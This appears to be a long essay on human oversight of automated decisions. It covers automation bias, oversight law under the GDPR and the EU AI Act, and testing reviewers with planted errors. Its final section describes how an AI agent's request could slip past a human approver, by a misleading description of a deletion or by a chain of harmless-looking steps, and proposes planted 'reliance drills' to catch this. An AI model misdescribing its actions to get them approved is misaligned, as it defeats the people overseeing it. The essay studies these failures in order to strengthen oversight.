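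The opposite view is that the crew ignored accurate information from the machine. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks about the inquiry, that sailors under pressure had misread the radar data. Crowe and Fogarty both concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The best evidence for this view is that the adviser passed on the report of descent without checking the readout directly in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. He said of his colleagues' reports, "I had no reason to doubt them."

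The counterfactual test shows that each view fits a different input. If the airliner had been descending, Rogers would have heard much the same report, so the altitude on Aegis seems to have had little influence on his decision in the final seconds. The transponder reading did have an influence, because it started the belief that the aircraft was an F-14. Several people who trusted one another stood between these readings and Rogers, whereas each participant in the experiments on military decision aids saw the machine's advice directly.

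The two views may also put too much emphasis on the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdown as one of four case studies for a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. The inquiry partly supports this theory. It found that the transponder equipment did not follow the selected aircraft and that the main displays did not show altitude. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into changing both.

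### The captain of the *Sides*

Commander David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he saw the correct altitude on his own ship's equipment. His crew aimed a missile radar at the aircraft, and it did not react as a fighter probably would have. It also gave off no signals typical of an F-14. According to Cox, Carlson judged it to be a civilian airliner. The inquiry's timeline records only that he considered it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and because of doubts about how well an F-14 could attack ships.

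Carlson heard the F-14 report but had accurate data and still reached the right conclusion. This suggests that correcting the false reports might have changed Rogers's decision. The comparison is imperfect because Carlson was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards him.

Carlson did not tell Rogers what he thought because, Cox explains, he assumed the *Vincennes*, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did. Aegis did have accurate data, but the people advising Rogers were not using it. Carlson's trust in the machine kept him from offering the independent check they needed. If he had reported that his own radar showed the aircraft climbing, his message might have carried more weight than the officer's suggestion that it could be commercial, but nobody can know whether it would have changed Rogers's mind.

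### Petrov's false alarm

Five years earlier, in 1983, an early-warning system had detected what looked like incoming American missiles. According to Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not respond with force. Coco contrasts him with the operators of a Patriot missile battery in 2003, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the system's mistaken identification and shot down a British aircraft, killing both crew members. Petrov's decision may have prevented a catastrophe, but an officer who disbelieved every alarm would have made the same decision. To know whether Petrov could tell a real attack from a false alarm, we would also need to know what he would have done if the missiles had been real.

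## What the law asks of the human in an automated decision

Several laws on automated decisions depend on some version of the counterfactual test. Some test whether a person influences the result, while others test whether a machine influences the person. An employer can therefore comply with one law and breach another with the same employee doing the same work.

### Whether the human influences the result

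Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a welfare benefit. European data protection authorities treat this as a general ban with three exceptions: a law authorises the decision, a contract makes it necessary, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation outside these exceptions has a strong reason to involve an employee in the decision.

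Under the authorities' guidance on Article 22, an organisation cannot avoid the ban by employing someone who routinely applies automated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The guidance makes most sense if "actual influence" requires a person who would change the result when the facts called for it, whether or not they did this time. Requiring that the outcome would have been different without the person is too strict for a single decision, because the independent reviewer in the benefits office would then have no influence whenever he agreed with the software. Under the guidance, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account. The reviewer's involvement was real even when he agreed, because he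 would have decided differently if the file had been different.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point to another difficulty with testing a person's influence by removing her. They distinguish a human who works like a gate, because no decision can be made without her, from one who works like a switch, because she can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. If a loan needs a clerk's signature, removing the clerk stops every loan. By this test, taken literally, she would count as influencing all of them, even if she signs whatever arrives. The useful comparison is with a process that requires no signature.

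Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 concerns only whether a human was present in the decision chain, so a person who rubber-stamps the decision can satisfy it. The authorities reject that reading in their guidance, but their guidance is not itself law.

UK data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, so the machine's influence on the decision matters.

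### Whether the machine influences the human

Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply to the agency even when someone at the bank makes the final decision.

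The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This is an agreement rate for low scores, and a bank with its own information might have refused the same people without the score. The score is more likely to have caused the refusals if the bank knew little else about the applicants.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, set a lower threshold. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, which meant, in part, that the factor had to be "capable of altering the outcome". A score could meet that requirement even if it rarely changed a decision. Lawmakers postponed the law and reopened its terms before it took effect, so the wording serves here as an example of a legal test, not a guide to Colorado's current rules.

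The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the high-risk list, broadly if they do not materially influence decisions. A company might hope to qualify for this exemption by adding a human reviewer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, rule this out if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output.

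### A clerk who accepts 97% of scores

Suppose a lender's software scores 1,000 loan applications and recommends granting or refusing each one. A clerk follows 970 of the recommendations. Her agreement rate does not show whether her review meets any of these standards, and each standard requires different evidence.

| Standard | What the 97% leaves open | Useful further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on Article 22 | Whether she would have changed the other 970 results if the facts had required it | Her authority, the data she consulted, and her response to files that contradict the score |
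| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Whether she helped to make the decisions or only confirmed them | The same, and how far the decisions depend on profiling |
| *SCHUFA* | Whether different scores would have led to different decisions | Her decisions on similar files with the scores reversed |
| Colorado's 2024 wording | Whether a different score could have changed a decision | An example in which it did |
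| Article 14 of the AI Act | Whether she can recognise and stop the software's errors | Her training, tools and authority, and which recommendations she rejected |

If the software's recommendations would otherwise have taken effect, removing her would have changed the 30 results where she departed from them. But she might never have opened the other files.

For *SCHUFA*, what matters is how often she follows a recommendation to refuse, and the overall agreement rate can hide this. Suppose the software recommends granting 900 loans and refusing 100. Her agreement rate is 97% whether the 30 departures are all loans she granted against its advice or all loans she refused against it. But she follows only 70% of its recommendations to refuse in the first case, and all of them in the second.

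The lender could hide the scores for a random sample of applications and compare her decisions with the hidden recommendations. If she agreed with 90% of them, seeing the scores would have raised her agreement by seven percentage points. Under the same assumptions as for the bail judge, this would show only that she complies with the score in between 7% and 97% of cases.

Reversing the scores on closed files would give a more precise answer. Suppose she accepts 97 of 100 genuine recommendations and 80 of 100 reversed ones on similar files. If she never defies the software, the score determines her decision in 97 + 80 − 100 = 77 cases out of 100. That would be good evidence that she relies heavily on the score.

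In this example, 77 of the 97 decisions that matched the genuine recommendation, or about 79%, depended on it. Without other information about a rejected loan applicant's case, that is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a different score would have changed his result. It does not prove that his result would have changed, and details of his file could make the chance much higher or lower. A court therefore has to decide whether a pattern across many applicants is enough, or whether he needs evidence about his own decision.

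The number of recommendations the clerk rejects doesn't determine how many errors she catches. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. At best, all 30 of her rejections are among them, so she catches 60% of the errors and raises the number of correct decisions from 950 to 980. At worst, she rejects 30 correct recommendations and catches no errors, which lowers the number to 920.

### Article 14 and automation bias

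Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

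These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 concerns what an overseer can do. A system could comply even if nobody ever overrode it, as long as the overseer could have done so when necessary. Baum and Laux therefore think a well-prepared person who can interrupt an automatic process may protect people better than one who has to approve every decision. A person with both roles may find it harder to stay critical of a process she helps to run. They suggest that someone else should then review the overall pattern of decisions.

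Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. As far as they know, no earlier EU law had named a cognitive bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier find that the EU AI Act gives providers the duty to address automation bias, even though deployers control some of its causes. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the working environment and much of the training. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of the bias, while Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as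 far as they control the causes.

They also worry that providers will treat printing a warning as enough to meet the duty. They argue that Article 14 requires effective measures because its aim is effective oversight. The flight experiments support their concern, since on-screen reminders did not help significantly and training about the bias reduced only commission errors.

Encouraging people to distrust AI can also go too far. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, so a provider that wants to avoid blame might design its system to make overseers reject more advice, good or bad. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer and the people affected would then lose the benefit of the good advice that overseers reject.

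It would be hard to prove in court that automation bias caused a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier say that one decision is rarely enough evidence and that re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably be too expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and the records, including time stamps. If a loan clerk approved 200 files at four seconds each, she probably did not read them. A two-minute gap between decisions shows much less about whether she read the file, since she might have spent that time on the phone.

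For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second student did not significantly reduce errors, but those students worked as a pair. Separate checks could work better if each person reaches a judgment before hearing the other's, but both would still see the same proposed match and could make the same mistake.

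### The case against relying on overseers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about criminal-justice risk tools or Allegheny County's screening tool. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, others emphasise human discretion, and others require meaningful human input.

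His argument has five premises:

1. These policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if the overseer can do what the policy expects, such as catching a bad prediction or adapting the decision to an unusual case.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore fail to provide the protection that justifies using the algorithm.
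5. They nevertheless make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and they allow agencies and vendors to shift blame to front-line staff.

Green concludes that legislators should stop relying on human oversight as the remedy. Instead, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. An agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight.

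The third premise is well supported as long as "reliably" is taken literally. Earlier sections described judges, radiologists and students who followed wrong advice that they could have checked. But the child-welfare screeners did not blindly follow scores that were too low, and the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. People can sometimes oversee these systems well, so it would be too strong to claim that oversight always fails.

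An unreliable overseer can also be better than none, which makes the fifth premise crucial. Suppose an algorithm would wrongly deny benefits to 100 people a year, and an overseer would prevent 30 of those errors. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, requiring an overseer reduces wrongful denials from 100 to 70. But if the agency adopted the algorithm only because of the oversight rule, and would otherwise have kept an older process that wrongly denied benefits to 50 people a year, the rule has increased wrongful denials from 50 to 70.

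Experiments on individual reviewers cannot show which of these would have happened, because that depends on what agencies would have done without the rule, which probably varies between agencies. Green's proposal is easier to defend than his general claim about legitimacy, because it makes sense in either case to ask for evidence before an agency relies on an overseer.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

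The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300 when invested, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "fair" models used applicants' age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

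In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. They received more money if one of their chosen applicants had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

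Professionals without AI favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared among those with the fair AI, while those with the generic AI favoured men. If the overseers had fully corrected the generic AI's bias, their choices would have resembled those of the group without AI. On nationality, professionals without AI favoured Germans, and the fair AI did not reduce that bias. Those with the generic AI also discriminated against Italians.

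The advice changed these patterns even though the professionals often rejected it. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. An auditor who looked only at agreement rates would conclude that the professionals mostly ignored the AI, and might miss that the generic AI had reversed their preference between men and women.

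Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, so they gave the advice too little weight for the task. As with the radiologists, the advice still influenced them in a harmful direction. The researchers acknowledge that the models' accuracy may be somewhat overstated because they did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

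Professionals who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly. This tendency was about equally strong with no AI, the fair AI and the generic AI, so the AI neither offset nor amplified people's own biases.

The experiment is a demanding test of oversight in one respect. It paid people to pick the best performers and did not instruct them to prevent discrimination, so correcting the generic AI could cost them money. Real employers may create similar pressures. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A later report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends providing such guidance, letting users explain their overrides, and monitoring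 the combined decisions for bias. Monitoring the combined decisions can show how people use the AI's advice, which testing the AI alone would not.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The professionals in the experiment could reject the AI's advice and knew that the generic version might discriminate, but they had little reason to prevent it. A framework by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, helps to locate such failures. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and says that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

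- **Causal power:** She can change the system or its effects enough to avert the risk. A stop button that does not work gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".
- **Knowledge:** She knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it. Captain Rogers had the power to hold his fire, but his crew had given him false information about the aircraft.
- **Self-control:** She can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack this if the work is so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
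- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risk. A judge who recognises a bad recommendation but follows it to avoid blame does not fully meet this condition.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are enough to make a person morally responsible. An overseer who meets them but has the wrong intentions is responsible but not effective. It is unfair to blame an overseer for a harm she lacked the power or knowledge to prevent. This is also part of Green's objection to making front-line staff answer for flawed algorithms.

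The framework describes what effective oversight requires but does not show that many people can provide it, so it does not refute Green. It does turn his general doubt into questions about a particular job. The child-welfare screeners, for example, had records independent of the faulty scores, so they were more likely to meet the knowledge condition than someone who saw only a number. The framework does not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, which depends on the risk.

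Giving an overseer more power can conflict with safety if many of her options are dangerous. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available, or only four, two or one. The available actions included the correct one in each of the first nine emergencies, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

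People with only one available action chose correctly more often than the others but felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two, four or six actions felt about equally responsible, and their accuracy did not improve significantly when they had fewer actions. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in less than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not save the drone.

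The study suggests that a designer can remove some bad options without making people feel like bystanders. But it measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. If the AI leaves one safe action and one obviously bad one, an overseer may feel that she is choosing when the AI has in effect chosen for her. The AI also never removed the correct action in the first nine emergencies, so the study does not show how well an overseer with restricted options would cope if it did.

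### Checking whether oversight works

An inspector cannot observe knowledge or intentions directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and has completed training, and that the system has a stop button. Or the inspector could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect its errors and intervene correctly.

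The loan clerk could pass the checklist and still approve every wrong score. An empirical test would reveal this, but it costs more and requires people who know how to run such studies. Its results may also no longer apply after a software update, a change of staff or a move to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by testing overseers when a checklist gives no clear answer.

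Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard also tests the overseer's influence, so a year without accidents is not enough to meet it. They also describe three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. The clerk might be able to take over during a computer failure but still be poor at spotting a wrong score.

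Any test that counts errors needs an agreed definition of an error, and for fairness there may not be one. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's standard. Selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. With numbers this small, the employer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not decide the matter by a fixed percentage alone. An overseer who accepts the list has missed an error by the provider's definition, but not necessarily by the employer's or a court's.

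## Testing human reviewers with planted errors

An organisation cannot learn what share of a machine's errors its reviewers catch by counting the errors they report, because the ones they miss go unrecorded. Airports have the same problem with baggage screening. If a screener overlooks a knife, nobody at the checkpoint finds out, and real bombs are too rare to test screeners. Many airports therefore plant images of threats among the real bags and record whether screeners notice them. An organisation can test its reviewers in the same way, by planting errors in the machine output they check. Unlike the laboratory trials with clinicians, this method tests people during their ordinary work.

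### Fictional threats in real baggage

Baggage screeners call this method threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the software planted it. If so, she examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. Screeners also get a message when they miss a planted image.

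A screener's hit rate is the share of planted images that she detects. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The images varied in difficulty, so a screener who happened to get easy ones would look better than she was. The researchers measured how many images it takes for this luck to even out. They used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. It took 159 images to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the screener, and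 357 to reach 0.9.

By the last six months these numbers had doubled, and a reliability of 0.9 required 728 images, more than any screener saw. The average hit rate had climbed to around 90%, and a test that nearly everyone passes does little to separate good screeners from excellent ones. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so many could have stayed in use for years.

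The researchers also compared the hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a screener with a hit rate of 90% will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats.

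One reason is that some planted images look artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an angle that doesn't match the objects around it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 planted images. Screeners were no better at finding threats that seemed to pass through another object, but they more easily found threats at odd angles, which occurred in about one image in six. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The number of objects around the threat mattered more. When the researchers excluded threats planted among few other objects, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag.

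### Why people miss rare errors

Planted images also make threats more common, which matters because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

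Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

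The two readings also took place in different settings, because the radiologists would have become suspicious if half of the patients in a clinic had cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder with patients they believe are real. This argument is only partly convincing, since people who know they are in a study may also take more care. Still, false alarms moved in the opposite direction, from 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. Together, the changes suggest that radiologists demand stronger evidence before reporting something rare.

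People also tend to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often corrects dates that software has misread may therefore still overlook the one file in a thousand where the software has confused two people.

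Some misses are only slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who seldom see a target start to answer faster, and that they miss far fewer targets when they can correct an answer. But Chen and Howe point out in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that letting people correct their answers did not solve the problem in harder searches. An "undo" button would help a reviewer who clicked too quickly, but not one who had misjudged the file.

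Making targets more common can help people find them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tried slower responses, searching in pairs and several other remedies. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested newly trained airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The improvement carried over from a set of bags with many threats to a later set with few, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

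Chen and Howe tested a permanent version of this remedy for breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram. Under the proposed system, only one would read it, and radiologists would use the time saved to read planted cases. In experiments with volunteers and simulated images, the planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers found more of the real targets but also reported more false ones, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that the volunteers had become better at telling real targets from false ones. In one experiment, volunteers took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe advise against trying the system in a clinic.

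These results matter for anyone who oversees accurate software, because its errors are rare. A reviewer who catches 88% of errors in a training course where half of the recommendations are wrong may catch far fewer on the job.

### A procedure for reviewers of machine output

Maguire and Dunn set out a plan to evaluate this method at airports, where screeners check the results of the CTX 5000, a scanner that automatically looks for explosives in checked baggage. When a bag sets off the alarm, the screener has to decide whether the threat is real, much as a loan clerk has to decide whether a machine's recommendation is good.

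The benefits office from the first section could test its reviewers in six steps:

1. Collect closed applications whose correct outcome is well established, and change the names and reference numbers.
2. Let chance decide whether each application carries the right recommendation or the wrong one.
3. Tell reviewers that tests will take place, then add the files to their queues slowly, in the same format as live ones.
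4. Prevent any decision on a test file from reaching the payment system.
5. Record separately how often each reviewer accepts right and wrong recommendations.
6. Tell the reviewer afterwards that the file was a test, and whether she was right.

Evans and colleagues similarly gave their planted mammograms invented names, dates of birth and identification numbers, and blocked them from official interpretation. The radiologists had consented to the study but did not know which cases were planted. They learned that a case was part of the study only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

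The office could instead reverse the recommendation on a live application and hold the decision until it has told the reviewer about the change. This would save the work of preparing closed files, but a software fault could then deny someone a benefit. Even if the hold works, the false advice may still influence the reviewer when she decides again, so a second reviewer would have to take over the file. Using closed files avoids both problems.

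Choosing which errors to plant is harder. Reversing recommendations at random lets the office estimate how often the advice determines a decision, using the calculation in the first section. But a random reversal may be easier to spot than a real error. The office could instead use the software's past errors, although the office's records contain mainly errors that somebody noticed. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this bias by including mammograms that radiologists had judged normal one or two years before the cancer was found. An office could similarly look for errors that were discovered only on appeal.

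### Including right recommendations

A test made up only of wrong recommendations would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejected everything. The table compares this reviewer with three colleagues.

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Right recommendations accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Suspicious | 90% | 70% | 60 points |
| Careful | 80% | 95% | 75 points |
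| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

Suppose that 1,000 live recommendations include 20 errors. The suspicious reviewer would catch 18 of them and the careful one 16. But the suspicious reviewer would also reject 294 of the 980 correct recommendations, 245 more than the careful reviewer, who would reject 49.

Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate from the airport data, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of water. They suggest using complete images prepared in advance, some with a threat and some without. This is easier for checked baggage, where the screener cannot see the real bag and notice that it does not match the picture.

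### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If they catch 88 of the next 100 after training, the eight-point gain has a margin of error of about ten points, so the training may have had no effect.

A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. If a reviewer really missed 5% of errors, the chance that she would catch 60 in a row is

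0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or a little under 5%. A record of no misses in 60 is therefore still compatible with a miss rate of about 5%. More generally, the upper limit after a perfect run is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors, so the office would need about 300 without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%.

A team can reach numbers this large much more easily than one person can. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 500 files a month, including ten test files, five of which have wrong recommendations. Together they see 100 planted errors in two months, but each reviewer alone needs 20 months. By then the software, the rules or the reviewer's habits may have changed.

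Judging individual reviewers on fewer cases can be unfair. If 20 reviewers each catch 80% of errors in the long run, and the office tests each with 20 planted errors, there is about an even chance that at least one will catch 12 or fewer. That reviewer's manager might send her for retraining when she was only unlucky.

A team can also use its catch rate on planted errors to estimate how many real errors it misses. Suppose reviewers caught 40 confirmed errors in live files last year. If they catch 80% of all errors, the software made about 50 and they missed ten. The confidence interval of 71% to 87% gives a range of roughly 6 to 16 missed errors. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 60% of real errors, they missed about 27. The airport's covert tests are a reason to expect that real errors are harder to catch.

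### People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Some agents ask a person for permission before certain actions. The share of requests the person grants is their approval rate, a kind of agreement rate with the same weakness.

An approval rate can still be useful. A reviewer who has approved every one of several thousand requests has not stopped anything so far. If her rate drops suddenly after a software update, the agent may have started making unusual requests. The rate also helps an organisation identify requests that people almost never refuse and consider whether they need human review.

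A reviewer's approval rate does not show whether she stops the actions that matter. Suppose two programmers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 950 are routine, such as reading a file, and 50 could do lasting damage, such as deleting data. One programmer approves all the routine requests and refuses 20 of the risky ones. The other refuses 20 routine requests and approves all the risky ones. Both have an approval rate of 98%. Separate rates for routine and risky requests would distinguish the two, but would not show whether the first programmer refused the right 20 risky requests.

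Planted requests could answer that question. While an agent is working on a website, for example, the organisation could insert a request to delete an unrelated folder of customer records. A control program would intercept the programmer's answer so that approving the request deletes nothing. To check whether she refuses all deletions, the organisation would also plant harmless requests, such as deleting a temporary folder the agent has just created. Some people call these exercises reliance drills.

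The test could also show whether she reads the command or relies on the agent's description of it, since agents often provide both. In some planted requests, both could reveal the problem, while in others the description could mention "temporary files" when the command names the customer records. If she catches most of the openly harmful requests but few of the misdescribed ones, she is probably relying on the description. If so, she lacks the independent information that Allegheny County's screeners had when their risk scores were wrong.

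Human review of agents is harder to test than review of software that gives one recommendation per case, because a single decision may not determine the outcome. An agent that cannot delete a folder might overwrite its contents instead, so a refusal prevents the harm only if the reviewer also stops the alternative. Harm can also come from several requests that each look reasonable, such as copying a file, changing who can read it and sending a link. An organisation should therefore plant some sequences of requests and score whether the harmful result would have occurred.

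The number of requests may affect how people review them. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors people caught. Planted errors could test whether selective checking works better. A programmer could receive all requests in some weeks and only the riskier ones in others, with the same planted errors in both.

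Someone also has to act on the results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person stops or changes individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where others watch performance over time and change the system or the way people work. The programmer who approves requests usually cannot redesign the approval screen. If she misses most planted errors late in the day, those doing systemic oversight could reduce the number of requests or shorten her shifts.

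Even a good result should be interpreted cautiously when the stakes are high. If a company's approvers catch all 60 planted requests, their miss rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, they would let through about 20 of 400 harmful requests a year.

### Risks of testing people at work

Test files take time away from real ones. If they make up 2% of the queue and take as long as other files, they use about 2% of reviewers' time. That is easy to justify in a benefits office but harder in an emergency department, where a planted case could delay a patient. A hospital could restrict tests to work that can wait. For example, Evans and colleagues used mammograms that radiologists were reading hours or days after the women's appointments.

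Reviewers may also resent the tests, especially if they learn about them only after failing one. An office can avoid this by telling reviewers in advance that some cases will be planted, without saying which. Airport screeners routinely work under this arrangement. Penalizing reviewers for missed errors is harder to defend, because an office that tests each reviewer with only a few dozen errors will often punish people who were just unlucky. The office could begin by reporting results only for the team.

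Planted errors could also damage trust in the software, because a reviewer who sees several obviously wrong recommendations may conclude that it is unreliable and start to reject good advice. Promptly telling her which errors were planted lets her distinguish them from the software's own.

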